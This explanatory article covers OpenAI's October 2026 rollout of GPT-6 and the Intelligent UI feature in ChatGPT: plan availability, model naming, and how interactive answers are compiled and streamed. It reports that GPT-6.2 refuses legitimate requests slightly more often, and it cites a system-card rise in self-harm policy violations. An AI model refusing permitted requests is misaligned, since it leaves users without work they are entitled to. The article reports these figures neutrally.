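# GPT-6 and Intelligent UI in ChatGPT: the October 2026 rollout

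## What are ChatGPT, GPT-6 and Intelligent UI?

On October 7, 2026, OpenAI began moving ordinary conversations in ChatGPT, its AI chatbot, to a new generation of models called GPT-6. People on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans came first, and those on the Free and Go plans followed from October 8. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and Intelligent UI for everyone* (2026). With GPT-6, an answer can contain charts, maps, forms, buttons and small working tools alongside the text, a feature OpenAI calls Intelligent UI. The answer can also start to appear before the model has finished working on the question.

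ChatGPT is an app and a website where a person types or speaks a request and gets a reply. OpenAI, a San Francisco company that started in 2015, launched it in November 2022. CTV News reported that it had 900 million weekly users by late February 2026, and some months later OpenAI announced that it had passed a billion active users. OpenAI's October figure is about a third higher than February's. All these figures are OpenAI's own counts.

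GPT-6 is the group of models that write ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI can change the model without replacing the app, and it updated or replaced the everyday model in May, June and August 2026. The October release also changed the form of the replies.

### How the software produces an answer

A language model is a program trained on an enormous body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To write a reply, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again, often many hundreds of times. Further training, partly on examples and ratings from people, teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

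A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. It tries an approach, checks the result, and sometimes switches to another. OpenAI calls this generated text thinking, and the user never sees most of it. Thinking helps most with problems that have many steps, but it delays the answer, so ChatGPT offers a setting for reasoning effort, which runs from Instant (little or no thinking) to Extra High.

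Because tokens come one after another, ChatGPT can show each one immediately. This is called streaming, and it makes a reply seem to type itself. Streaming helped less with reasoning models. *GPT-6向所有用户开放，ChatGPT交互升级* (杨, 2026), published on the Chinese technology site DoNews, explains that these models usually had to finish thinking before they gave any answer, so the user saw a blank space until the text began to stream. GPT-6 in ChatGPT can begin the answer while it is still thinking or searching the web, and add what it finds later.

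The "UI" in Intelligent UI stands for user interface, meaning everything on a screen that a person reads, presses or fills in. In most software, designers settle the interface, such as the transfer form in a banking app, months before anyone uses it. With Intelligent UI, the model does part of that work, putting together the controls for a single answer when the user asks. This technique is generally called generative UI. It is harder to stream than text because a partly generated form is mostly useless, while a partly generated paragraph is still readable. OpenAI built a library of ready-made interface parts and a special compiler to deal with this problem.

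### A lamb roast, before and after

Until October 2026, an ordinary ChatGPT answer was a document with paragraphs, headings, bulleted lists, and sometimes a table or picture. The user could read it, copy it, or ask for another.

One exception was the interactive flashcards that OpenAI added on September 22. A user names a topic or uploads notes, and ChatGPT makes a deck of cards that the user can flip, shuffle, and mark as known or unknown. Every deck works the same way because OpenAI designed a single format, and the model fills in the questions and answers.

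One of OpenAI's examples of the new kind of answer is a lamb roast planner that updates the quantities to buy when the user changes the number of guests. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *GPT-6向免费用户开放，ChatGPT新增交互界面* (2026), describes the same behaviour for group meals in general, and 杨 mentions answers that combine a recipe with a cooking timetable.

In the older format, if a shopping list was for six people and two more guests accepted, the cook had two options. The cook could multiply every quantity by eight sixths, which would raise a 2.4 kg leg of lamb to 3.2 kg, or send another message and wait for a second list. The planner has a control that does the multiplication, so the cook can try seven, eight and ten guests in a few seconds.

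The convenience depends on the rule behind the control being correct. The quantity of potatoes should increase in proportion to the number of guests, but the roasting time should not, so a planner that scaled both the same way would get the roasting time wrong. A careful reader can catch a single mistake in a written answer, but a mistake in a calculator's rule can produce wrong results at nearly every setting, and the user sees only the results.

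OpenAI's announcement opens with another example, a request to break down the design of a seven-speed bicycle. It shows the result under three labels, "Chat", "Images" and "Intelligent UI", alongside a row of choices for the frame, wheels, drivetrain, brakes and cockpit. Other examples include a bill splitter, a savings calculator, small games, a road-trip map that marks detours worth taking, and diagrams that let students change an input and see how the outcome changes. ChatGPT can choose the format without being told, and according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), it can still give a simple text answer when that works best.

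### What the names mean

OpenAI's model names have two parts. The number gives the generation, and a decimal marks an update within it, so GPT-5.6 belongs to the fifth generation and GPT-6.1 to the sixth. The word after the number shows the model's place in the range, from large and expensive to small and cheap. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6, it described Sol as the flagship, Terra as a capable lower-cost option, and Luna as the fastest and most cost-efficient. GPT-6 added Astra above Sol.

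The differences between the models can be large. OpenAI advertises GPT-6.1 Sol as having nearly Astra's intelligence for coding, computer use and professional work, at one fifth of Astra's standard price per token. That price applies to the API, which other companies' programs use to send requests to OpenAI's models. ChatGPT users pay a monthly fee or nothing, so the difference affects them mainly through which model their plan includes. OpenAI's *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026) presents GPT-6 as a suite of models that developers choose from according to the task.

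The naming scheme can be confusing in practice because some terms have had more than one meaning. "Instant" was part of a model's name as recently as the summer, in GPT-5.5 Instant, and is now a setting that several models share. "Pro" is both a subscription plan and a reasoning option inside ChatGPT. The Pro option runs on Astra and does not support Intelligent UI, even though it is the most expensive choice.

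"GPT-6 Sol" refers to two different models. ChatGPT has three main parts: Chat for ordinary conversation, Work for longer office tasks, and Codex for programming. OpenAI released one GPT-6 Sol for Work, Codex and the API in September, and another for Chat, tuned for everyday conversation, in October. The same is true of Luna. A test result for "GPT-6 Sol" therefore means little unless the reader knows which month's model was tested.

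### From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6

| Date (2026) | Release | Where people could use it |
|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, July versions | Work and Codex |
| August 6 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, August versions | Chat |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations, then paid ChatGPT plans and the API |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September versions | Work, Codex and the API |
| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Work and Codex |
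| October 7–8 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, October versions | Chat |
| October 26 | GPT-6.1 Terra | Work and Codex |

The August release matters most for judging the October one because it set the baseline for GPT-6. Before August, the everyday model in ChatGPT was GPT-5.5 Instant. On August 6, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for Free and Go users and gave Plus and Pro users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol with a slider for how much effort goes into a response.

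OpenAI documented the change in a system card, a developer's report on the safety tests of a model it releases. The card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), covers how often the models produce content that OpenAI's policies forbid, how they respond to users in distress, and how well they resist jailbreaks (attempts by a user to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads). It also covers medical questions, factual errors and dangerous capabilities. For the first time, OpenAI included separate tests for users under 18.

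Some of the August gains were substantial. OpenAI had another language model with web access check the factual claims in answers to three sets of difficult prompts. Sol's rate of factual errors was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. Luna's was more than 60% lower on medical, legal and financial questions, and about 30% lower on the other two sets. On HealthBench Professional, which tests how well a model handles clinicians' questions, the score rose from 38.4 to 54.0 for Sol and to 44.1 for Luna. These scores are adjusted so that long answers don't earn extra credit.

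Sol did worse, however, than the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant on a self-harm test. OpenAI simulates long conversations in which an artificial user tries to draw out harmful replies about self-harm, and measures the share of the model's messages that stay within policy. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.967 and Sol scored 0.901, so the share of messages that broke policy roughly tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI reported seeing no such increase in experiments with real traffic and promised to investigate the discrepancy.

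The 9.9% figure is less worrying than it looks, though it still warrants some concern. OpenAI builds these tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, so the figure doesn't estimate what happens in ordinary use. OpenAI also measures safety at the lowest reasoning setting, because most conversations take place there, and capabilities at the highest, to find their upper limit. System card scores are useful for comparing a model with its predecessor on the same test, but not for much else.

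OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, about a year after GPT-5, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We're in the 'AGI Era' With Release of GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap" and told reporters that he personally believes OpenAI has reached artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That label is contested and has no agreed test. OpenAI also reported that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. A limited number of organisations got Astra on the first day, and paying ChatGPT users and developers got it over the following days.

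Sol and Luna came out on September 22, at about half the earlier price for developers. OpenAI said at the time that these models were separate from the ones in Chat, where the August versions of GPT-5.6 handled everyday questions for another two weeks. Work and Codex moved ahead again, to GPT-6.1 Sol, a week after Sol and Luna came out. So when GPT-6 reached Chat in October, it was new to most ChatGPT users but already one update behind the model subscribers could use in Work and Codex. Chat has remained behind since then, as OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on November 17.

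## Who received GPT-6 in ChatGPT, and when?

OpenAI began by rolling out GPT-6 Sol, the larger of its two new chat models, to the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. A day later, it began rolling out the smaller GPT-6 Luna to the Free and Go plans. OpenAI published a start date for each plan but no end date, so the table shows the earliest day an account could have received its new model.

| Tier | Rollout began | New model in Chat | Model it replaced | Conditions |
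|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | October 8 | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna | No access to Sol |
| Go | October 8 | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna | No access to Sol |
| Plus | October 7 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | No Extra High setting |
| Pro | October 7 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | Pro option stays on GPT-6 Astra |
| Business | October 7 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | Eligible workspaces only |
| Enterprise | October 7 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | Eligible workspaces; administrators can turn it off |
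| Edu | No date given | None named | Not applicable | Missing from the announcement |

GPT-6 became the default, but paying users could still choose GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 replaced the "Latest" entry in their model menu. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, a help page for company accounts, users on "Latest" moved to GPT-6 at the same reasoning effort, while those who had picked GPT-5.6 Sol by name stayed on it. Anyone still on GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen no interactive answers, because Intelligent UI needs GPT-6.

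In Enterprise workspaces, the accounts that large organisations run for their staff, administrators decide who can use which model. OpenAI tied GPT-6 in Chat to the existing access setting for GPT-6 Sol, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). It gave administrators no preview period in which to look at the feature before their staff could use it. If an organisation had already allowed GPT-6 Sol and its administrators did nothing, employees got interactive answers as soon as the rollout reached them. A week earlier, GPT-6.1 Sol had stayed off until Enterprise and Edu administrators switched it on.

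### Edu accounts, teenagers, countries and apps

OpenAI did not mention Edu, its plan for schools and universities, in either of its October 7 release notes. The omission is probably deliberate, because OpenAI named Edu when it released GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29 and GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26, both for Work and Codex. In its shared release notes for Enterprise and Edu customers, it also offered GPT-6 in Chat only to "eligible Enterprise workspaces". The wording could be loose, since the same entry refers readers to a page on Enterprise and Edu models. But by October 30, OpenAI's release notes still had no date for Edu.

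OpenAI gave no separate date for users under 18 either, and they most likely got GPT-6 along with everyone else on their plan. OpenAI usually states an age limit when a feature has one, and it announced none for GPT-6. By contrast, it restricted its always-on agents, called dots, to users aged 18 and over, and did the same with the suggested messages it added to Codex on October 9. News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026) reported that OpenAI also tested the new models for safety with teenagers, with mixed results.

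The rollout was global from the first day, and OpenAI named no countries that would have to wait. Some other ChatGPT features have been restricted by region. OpenAI offers ChatGPT's tool for connecting bank accounts only in the United States, and it excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK when it launched dots for Pro users.

Access to Intelligent UI depended more on the app than on the country. It works on the ChatGPT website and in up-to-date mobile apps, but not in the older desktop apps for macOS and Windows. OpenAI's main help page on the subject, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, advises their users to switch to the website. On the same computer, a question could produce a working calculator in the browser but not in the older app.

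### What separates the plans

OpenAI promised GPT-6 "for everyone" in the title of its announcement, and Engadget ran a similar headline, *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (Moon, 2026). Leaving Edu aside, both were accurate, since every plan from Free to Enterprise got a GPT-6 model, though not all plans got the same one.

Cost is the likely reason. OpenAI estimates that, in five hours, a Business user with a Standard seat can send 10 to 100 messages in Work and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, or 250 to 2,000 with GPT-5.6 Luna, so one Sol message uses as much of the allowance as 20 to 25 Luna messages. The ratio for GPT-6 may be different, since these figures are for the previous generation and for heavier tasks than ordinary chat, but they help explain why OpenAI can afford to give free users unlimited text chats with Luna.

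The plans also differ in how much thinking a user can ask for, and in how often.

| Plan | Reasoning effort in Chat | Pro option | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Instant, plus a Think button | No | Unlimited everyday text chats; separate limits on uploads, images, voice and data analysis |
| Go | Instant, plus a Think button | No | As Free, with higher limits for uploads, images and data analysis |
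| Plus | Instant, Medium, High | No | A limit on thinking |
| Pro | Instant to Extra High | Yes | An allowance for Pro models that depends on the price paid |
| Business | Instant to Extra High | Yes | 15 Pro messages a month (Standard seat) or 50 a week (Premium seat) |
| Enterprise | Instant to Extra High | Yes, if administrators allow it | Depends on the workspace |

A free user can therefore chat all day, subject to OpenAI's safeguards against abuse, and will reach the limits on file uploads or images first. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go* presents Go mainly as a way to raise those limits. Go does not include access to Sol. Interactive answers count as ordinary messages on every plan and have no separate quota.

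Paying users have a limited thinking allowance, and when they reach the limit, ChatGPT may continue with another available model. OpenAI's help page doesn't give a number for the Plus limit, so subscribers can't work out in advance how many High answers their monthly fee covers. Business users can also use up part of their allowance without choosing to, because ChatGPT sometimes adds reasoning automatically while the menu shows Instant. A setting called "Higher intelligence" controls this.

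The Pro option, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, has the tightest limits. A Premium seat gets 50 Pro messages a week, or about 217 a month, roughly fourteen times what a Standard seat gets. Both allowances also cover the older GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, so switching between the two models doesn't give users extra messages.

The Pro plan costs $100, $200 or $500 a month, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. The $500 tier adds faster service for Work and Codex, which doesn't affect ordinary chats. On the $200 tier, when a user runs out of GPT-6 Pro messages for the week, ChatGPT automatically switches to GPT-5.6 at Medium effort, an older model than the default on the much cheaper Plus plan. The user can switch back to GPT-6 manually.

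### One name, two models

The October versions of Sol and Luna differ from the September ones in their tuning for conversation. Tuning generally means extra training that changes how a model behaves, such as how long its answers are or how it handles a vague question. On October 7, OpenAI confirmed that Work and Codex would keep their existing models.

Two colleagues on a Business plan could both say they used GPT-6 Sol but have used different versions. If one asked a question in Chat, they got the October version. If the other opened Work and picked GPT-6 Sol from the list, they got the September version. They couldn't tell from the name alone whether a difference in their answers came from the model, the product around it, or ordinary variation between runs of the same model.

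The model appears as "GPT-6" in Chat's menu and as "GPT-6 Sol" in the menus of Work and Codex. But OpenAI's release notes and most news reports use "GPT-6 Sol" for all three.

Subscribers had a similar problem in September. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was coming to Plus, and a day later Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, wrote that it had arrived. Notebookcheck pointed out that Plus users still couldn't find it in their usual chat window. Plus included Astra in Work and Codex, but using it in Chat required a Pro plan.

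### Did the rollout finish on schedule?

The rollout seems to have started on schedule. News Wire reported on October 9, New Zealand time, that the models were reaching people there, including those on the free plan. Tom's Guide reported in the headline of *ChatGPT can now give you interactive answers* that free users would get the feature "starting today". Both reports followed OpenAI's announcement, and neither shows how many accounts had switched over.

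The rollout had no scheduled end date, and OpenAI's release notes up to October 30 do not announce its completion. A version of the Business help page that lists GPT-6.1 Terra, and so dates from late October, warned customers that GPT-6 might not have reached their workspace yet. In early December the main help page still described GPT-6 as "rolling out to eligible paid accounts". Some of this wording is probably outdated, because the same page also covers GPT-6.2, which came later.

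More seriously, the help page lists GPT-5.6 Luna as the model for Free and Go users, which contradicts the October 7 release note. The release note is more likely to be right because it is specific and dated, whereas the help page describes GPT-5.6 Luna as "becoming the default model", a change that dates from August. OpenAI appears to have updated the passages about paid plans but not those about free plans. Some free accounts may still not have changed over by December, but a free user who gets a bill splitter or an adjustable diagram in an ordinary chat almost certainly has GPT-6.

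### Which model answers now?

On October 16, OpenAI made the Pro option, GPT-6 Pro, faster and enabled it to split a task among several agents that work in parallel. Ten days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra only in Work, Codex and the API, so Chat did not change.

GPT-6.2 reached Chat after a short delay. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on November 17 as a preview in Work and Codex and through the API, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that early testers complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops or stopped before finishing a task. OpenAI responded that some testers had missed last-minute improvements.

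The Chat version followed on November 23. It is again a separate model, which Europa Press' *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026) describes as a version of GPT-6.2 Sol optimised for everyday conversation. Chat users waited six days for it, compared with fifteen between the September and October versions of GPT-6 Sol.

The update looks modest, judging by the summary of OpenAI's system card in *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* (Schock, 2026). The new model makes things up much less often than GPT-6 Sol on questions where users had earlier reported factual mistakes. Its error rate is about the same on other factual questions and on hard medical, legal and financial ones. It also refuses legitimate requests slightly more often and sticks more closely to OpenAI's default behaviour, even when a user is entitled to change it.

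Only Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users got GPT-6.2. Schock reports that OpenAI gave no date for Free or Go. In the October rollout, free users waited one day, and for about six and a half weeks every plan in the rollout had a model from the same release. Since November 23, free users have had a smaller and older model than the one those four plans get.

In early December, Free and Go chats most likely run on GPT-6 Luna. Accounts on the four paid plans use GPT-6.2 Sol at every effort level their plan includes, provided they have received the update. The model menu shows "GPT-6.2" on accounts with the update and "GPT-6" on those without it. The Pro option in Chat still runs on GPT-6 Astra, which is larger than GPT-6.2 Sol but from an earlier release. OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 Astra only in Work, Codex and the API.

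When GPT-6 displaced GPT-5.6 Sol in the October rollout, OpenAI assured users that the change would not retire older models. By November 24 it had set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, according to Blake (2026) in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*. Blake also found that some of the model's fans considered GPT-6.2 a poorer replacement. Once GPT-5.6 is retired, subscribers who chose it by name will have to move to a newer model, and OpenAI will need a different fallback for $200 subscribers who use up their Pro messages.

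## How does ChatGPT build an interactive answer?

GPT-6 writes a description of the charts and buttons in its answers. While it is still writing, a program in ChatGPT called a compiler translates that description into parts a person can see and press. OpenAI built the compiler and made the parts in advance. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 and Intelligent UI in ChatGPT* (2026) quotes the October announcement, which calls the parts "a library of native, streamable components".

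OpenAI hasn't published the format of these descriptions, but open-source developers have documented similar systems. One of them, OpenUI, has the same main parts as ChatGPT's system and shows how they can fit together, although OpenAI's version surely differs in its details.

### From a question to a description

Suppose someone asks how much they would have after saving $200 a month for 10 years at 4% a year, compounded monthly. The model receives the question, the earlier conversation and any standing instructions from the user, such as a request for short answers, and then chooses a format for its answer.

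Choosing a format probably doesn't require a separate program. The model writes token by token, so it can begin an answer with a slider just as it can begin one with the word "About". At the higher reasoning settings, the model can compare formats in its thinking before it chooses one. At Instant, the choice depends almost entirely on tendencies the model acquired in training.

A calculator is a reasonable response to the savings question, even though a short text reply would answer it, because people who ask about savings often have more than one plan in mind. They may want to know what happens at 5%, or whether another $50 a month would make much difference. If the same person asks what "compounded monthly" means, two sentences are enough. Dellinger reported in *OpenAI Wants ChatGPT to Stop Looking Like a Chatbot* (2026) that ChatGPT is supposed to stick to text for simple requests and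 to build an interface whenever a user asks for one.

Next, the model chooses and arranges components. The calculator needs a control for each of the three numbers in the question and a place to show the result. A chart of the balance over time would also help by showing how slowly interest builds up in the early years. The controls should probably come before the result, so that the order makes sense to someone reading down a phone screen.

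All of these parts can come from a library. The rule that connects them can't, because OpenAI doesn't know in advance what people will want to calculate, so the model has to write the rule itself. For regular savings it is a standard formula:

```
balance = deposit × ((1 + r)^n − 1) / r
```

Here r is the monthly interest rate and n is the number of months. A yearly rate of 4% gives a monthly rate of 0.04 / 12, or about 0.00333, and ten years contain 120 months. Raising 1.00333 to the power of 120 gives about 1.4908, so a dollar left in the account for ten years would grow to $1.49. Most of the deposits spend less time in the account. The rest of the formula adds them all up, giving $147.25 for savings of $1 a month. Saving $200 a month therefore produces about $29,450, of which $24,000 is the saver's own money and $5,450 is interest.

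Even this simple question requires the model to choose when in the month the deposits arrive. The formula assumes they arrive at the end. If they arrive at the beginning, each one earns an extra month of interest and the total is $29,548. Either assumption is defensible, but the calculator should state which it uses.

### What the description might look like

The following description is made up for illustration. OpenAI's real format may look quite different.

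```
page    = Column(title, deposit, years, rate, result, chart)
title   = Heading("How much will I save?")
deposit = Slider("Monthly deposit ($)", from 0 to 1000, start 200)
years   = Slider("Years", from 1 to 40, start 10)
rate    = Slider("Interest per year (%)", from 0 to 10, start 4)
r       = rate / 100 / 12
total   = deposit * ((1 + r)^(12 * years) - 1) / r
result  = Number("Final balance", total)
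chart   = LineChart("Balance by year", total, across years)
```

The first line sets the layout, a single column with six items. The next four create the heading and the sliders, each with a range and a starting value. Two lines contain the formula, and the last two display its result. The description doesn't include colours, fonts, the width of a slider or how it responds to touch, because the ready-made components already cover these.

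In OpenUI, a developer first defines a set of components, each with a schema that specifies exactly what information it needs. A slider's schema might require a label, a minimum and a maximum. OpenUI turns these definitions into written instructions for the model, which then writes its answer in OpenUI Lang, a compact language. According to *OpenUI*, a parser (a program that works out the structure of code) reads the answer line by line and checks it against the schemas, and a renderer displays the components. Developers can write their own components or start from a built-in set, which Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists as charts, forms, tables and layouts.

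The schema check catches some mistakes before the user sees them, such as a component that isn't in the library or a slider with no maximum. It can't detect a formula that is valid but wrong. For example, if the model treated the savings as a single deposit of $2,400 at the end of each year, with interest added once a year, the sliders would still work but the calculator would show $28,815, which is $635 too low.

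ChatGPT seems to differ from OpenUI in how the model learns about the components. The instructions sent with each OpenUI request list the available components, so a developer can connect almost any capable model. GPT-6 learned to use OpenAI's library during training, according to Dellinger. Wheatley (2026), in *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive*, writes that OpenAI "pretrained" the models on the library, but may be using the word loosely. Pretraining usually means the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, and developers normally teach a skill like this one at a later stage.

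A model trained to use the parts doesn't need to read a long list of them before every answer, and it can get a lot of practice combining them. But a developer who adds a component to an OpenUI library only has to generate new instructions, while OpenAI may have to retrain its model before the model uses a new part well. OpenAI could also describe the part in the hidden instructions that accompany each chat.

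### How an unfinished answer can appear on the screen

A conventional compiler translates a complete program before anyone runs it. ChatGPT's compiler has to start with the first few tokens, without knowing what will come next. With the made-up description above, it could proceed like this:

| Lines received | What the user could see |
|---|---|
| 1 | An empty column with space for six items |
| 1 to 3 | The heading and the deposit slider, with grey placeholders below |
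| 1 to 5 | All three sliders, but no result |
| 1 to 8 | The final balance, $29,450, which now responds to the sliders |
| 1 to 9 | The finished calculator with its chart |

Because the layout comes before the other lines, the software can reserve space for each part, and the page doesn't jump around as the rest arrives. If the layout came last, the software would have to guess where to put the sliders or wait until the end to show anything. If the person moves a slider before the result appears, the software has to keep the new setting when the later lines come in.

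A line that has only partly arrived is harder to handle. The number 200 may reach the compiler in two pieces, first "20" and then "0". For a fraction of a second, the description contains a valid monthly deposit of $20, and a program that doesn't check whether the line is complete would display it.

OpenUI can avoid this problem because its parser works with lines, and the end of a line shows that everything on it is complete. Another framework, GenUIKit, uses JSON, a common format for structured data in which every opening bracket needs a closing one. In one of its examples, a model describes a weather card showing that Tokyo is sunny and 22 degrees. The description arrives in several pieces, and an ordinary JSON parser couldn't read it until the last piece supplied the closing brackets. GenUIKit's parser keeps track of which brackets are open, whether it is inside a piece of text, and where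 each number ends. It adds the missing brackets so that the app always has a valid description to display. The card first appears as an outline and fills in as more data arrives.

OpenAI hasn't said how ChatGPT builds an interactive answer. A partly generated form can still be useful if the developer divides it into parts that make sense separately and shows each one once enough of it has arrived. A slider is ready when its label, range and starting value have arrived, while a line chart may need all its data.

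Some parts of an answer may also come from other systems. The menu in OpenAI's lamb roast example has a picture of each dish, which Dellinger thinks OpenAI's image model generated. Images usually take longer to generate than text, so a recipe could be readable well before its pictures appear. GPT-6 can also keep thinking or searching after it starts to answer, and the compiler may have to wait for it to finish before receiving the next component.

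### Why OpenAI uses ready-made parts

Alternatively, the model could write a small web page for each answer, as Google has done with its Gemini models. For the savings calculator, it would have to write HTML for the contents of the page, CSS to set the spacing and colours, and JavaScript to connect every slider to the result.

All this takes more tokens, so the user has to wait longer, and how much longer depends on the format. OpenUI Lang can use up to 67% fewer tokens than an equivalent description in JSON, according to Context7's *OpenUI*, a documentation page on the framework. In the project's best case, then, a description that takes 900 tokens in JSON would take about 300 and, at the same generating speed, arrive in a third of the time. A full web page would normally be longer than the JSON, because it has to include the styling and behaviour that a component library supplies.

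A web page is also harder to use before it is finished. A browser can display HTML as it arrives, but it needs a whole JavaScript program before it can run it. The script often comes last, so the sliders may appear quickly but not work until the page is complete.

The other advantage comes from what OpenAI's description calls "native". In app development, the word usually means that an app draws a button or slider with its own controls instead of opening a web page inside itself. The model can write one description, and the website and the phone app can each display it in their own way. On a phone, the slider can be big enough for a thumb, and the three controls can be stacked instead of side by side. If OpenAI discovers that a slider is hard to use with a screen reader, it can fix the component once for all later answers. With free-form pages, the model could repeat the mistake the next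 time it writes a slider.

OpenAI encourages the same consistency in apps that outside companies build for ChatGPT. According to its developer guide, it offers these companies an optional set of buttons, cards and input controls that match ChatGPT's style.

The tradeoff is that a component system can only show what its designers planned for, whereas a web page can contain almost anything a browser can display. A model with sliders, charts and tables can build a good mortgage calculator, but it would struggle to make a playable piano keyboard unless the library had a suitable component. Answers also tend to look alike, which is useful for a tool like a bill splitter but less so when someone wants an original design.

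OpenAI's examples include a demonstration of the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors, and a retro game that people can play inside the chat. The puzzle could consist of three buttons and a counter. The game is harder to explain with simple parts, because it needs rules for motion and collisions and has to redraw the screen many times a second. Either the library includes a general-purpose drawing area that the model can program, or ChatGPT lets the model write ordinary code for some answers. OpenAI hasn't published enough to tell which, but the system is probably less restrictive than "component library" suggests.

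### What happens when the user changes the rate

If the saver drags the interest rate from 4% to 5%, the balance should rise to about $31,056. The quickest way to update it is for the software to recalculate it without using the model. The slider stores the new value, and the software finds everything that depends on it. In the made-up description, these are the monthly rate, then the total, and then the number and chart that display the total. The software recalculates the values and redraws the parts of the screen that have changed. The deposit and the number of years stay the same.

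A computer or phone can do this in a few thousandths of a second, so the balance can change as the slider moves. If every movement were sent to GPT-6, the user would have to wait for a new answer each time, and the model might not do the calculation the same way twice.

The same speed makes a bad formula easy to discover, if the user tries the right setting. In the made-up calculator, the rate slider goes down to 0%, where r is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Depending on the software, the result might be an error, a blank or "NaN" ("not a number"). The correct answer is the sum of the deposits, $24,000. A good description would include a separate rule for a 0% rate, but a model that only checks the example in the question could easily leave it out.

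Follow-up questions can also be misread. Suppose the saver sets the rate to 5% and then types, "Is that enough for a deposit on a flat?" The model wrote the calculator with a starting rate of 4%, so its reply may refer to the old balance unless ChatGPT passes along the new rate with the message. Including the new balance in the question is safer.

Users can check the formula behind an interactive answer if the answer shows it. In *Make ChatGPT build you a calculator instead of giving you a lecture*, Komando (2026) describes using ChatGPT to help her sister decide whether to accept a weekend consulting job. ChatGPT first gave her a paragraph about work-life balance, which she found useless. When she asked for a calculator, she got sliders for hours, pay, taxes and mileage. The prompt she suggests to readers also asks ChatGPT to put the formula under the calculator.

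The job paid $30 an hour for two five-hour days, or $300. After 30% tax and $27.50 a day for petrol and parking, $155 remained. With four hours of driving, the job took 14 hours and paid $11.07 an hour. The arithmetic is correct, but the formula taxes the full $300, an assumption that is easy to miss. If the sister could deduct her travel costs before tax, which depends on tax law, she would keep $171.50, or $12.25 an hour. Moving the sliders would not reveal the assumption, but someone who knows the rules can spot it in the formula on the screen.

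Digital Matters gives organisations similar advice. It warns that the tools look finished and official, so it recommends that staff check the calculations before putting a result into a budget or board memo.

### How the model learned to design

The model needs training to build good interfaces from a library of parts. According to its October announcement, OpenAI had the model's interfaces judged for clarity, usefulness and completeness during training. The model also learned when interactivity helps and when plain text is enough.

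In this kind of training, the model generally attempts the same request several times, and people or another model compare the results. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the better ones. Over many thousands of requests, the model can learn preferences that would be hard to write down as rules, such as how many controls are too many.

A clear savings calculator would have labels and units that are easy to understand and a final balance that stands out. A useful one lets people change the numbers they are likely to wonder about, and a complete one has no missing inputs or buttons that do nothing. Correct arithmetic isn't explicitly among OpenAI's three criteria. A judge would presumably mark down a calculator that showed an absurd balance, but might not notice one that was $635 too low. Someone would have to work out the right answer separately or run the calculator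 at several settings to catch that error.

To teach the model when to use text, the judges also need to compare an interface with a short written answer to the same question, and sometimes prefer the written one. If they saw only interfaces, the model could learn to build better ones but not when to leave them out. Someone who asks for the boiling point of water at sea level wants a number, and an altitude slider would get in the way. The same slider might be the best part of the answer for someone planning to cook in the mountains.

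At OpenAI's media briefing on the release, product manager Aarush Selvan argued for the feature mainly by citing everyday tasks. When people are planning a recipe or a trip, or learning something, he said, "the most helpful answers aren't just text", according to Wheatley. He also said the goal was to make complicated subjects easier to learn. These are good reasons to offer interactive answers, but they don't settle how often the model should use them. That is the harder design problem, because ChatGPT answers everything from one-word questions to requests for a week's itinerary.

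OpenAI admits that the model's design judgement still needs work. For example, when Komando asked whether a job was worth taking, a question that involves numbers, the model gave general advice instead of building an interactive answer. The opposite mistake is adding an unnecessary chart or row of buttons, which takes up space and slows down reading. Some reviewers also received tools that didn't work, which is a separate problem from choosing the wrong format.

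### How users can get more or fewer visuals

The simplest way for users to control the format is to ask for the one they want, for example by replying "Make this an interactive calculator" to a paragraph or requesting plain text instead of a calculator. Specific requests help because they leave the model fewer details to fill in. In her prompt, Komando names each slider she wants and describes what the result should show.

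Users can make a lasting change with the "Layout and visuals" setting, which is on the website under Settings, then Personalization. Its "Simple" option makes ChatGPT use fewer visuals and interactive parts. If a user never sees interactive answers, this setting is the first thing to check, because someone may have chosen Simple and forgotten about it. Users can also state a preference for plain text in their custom instructions, which ChatGPT considers in every chat (Zazoom Social News, *Come togliere grafici e pulsanti dalle risposte di ChatGPT con GPT-6*, 2026).

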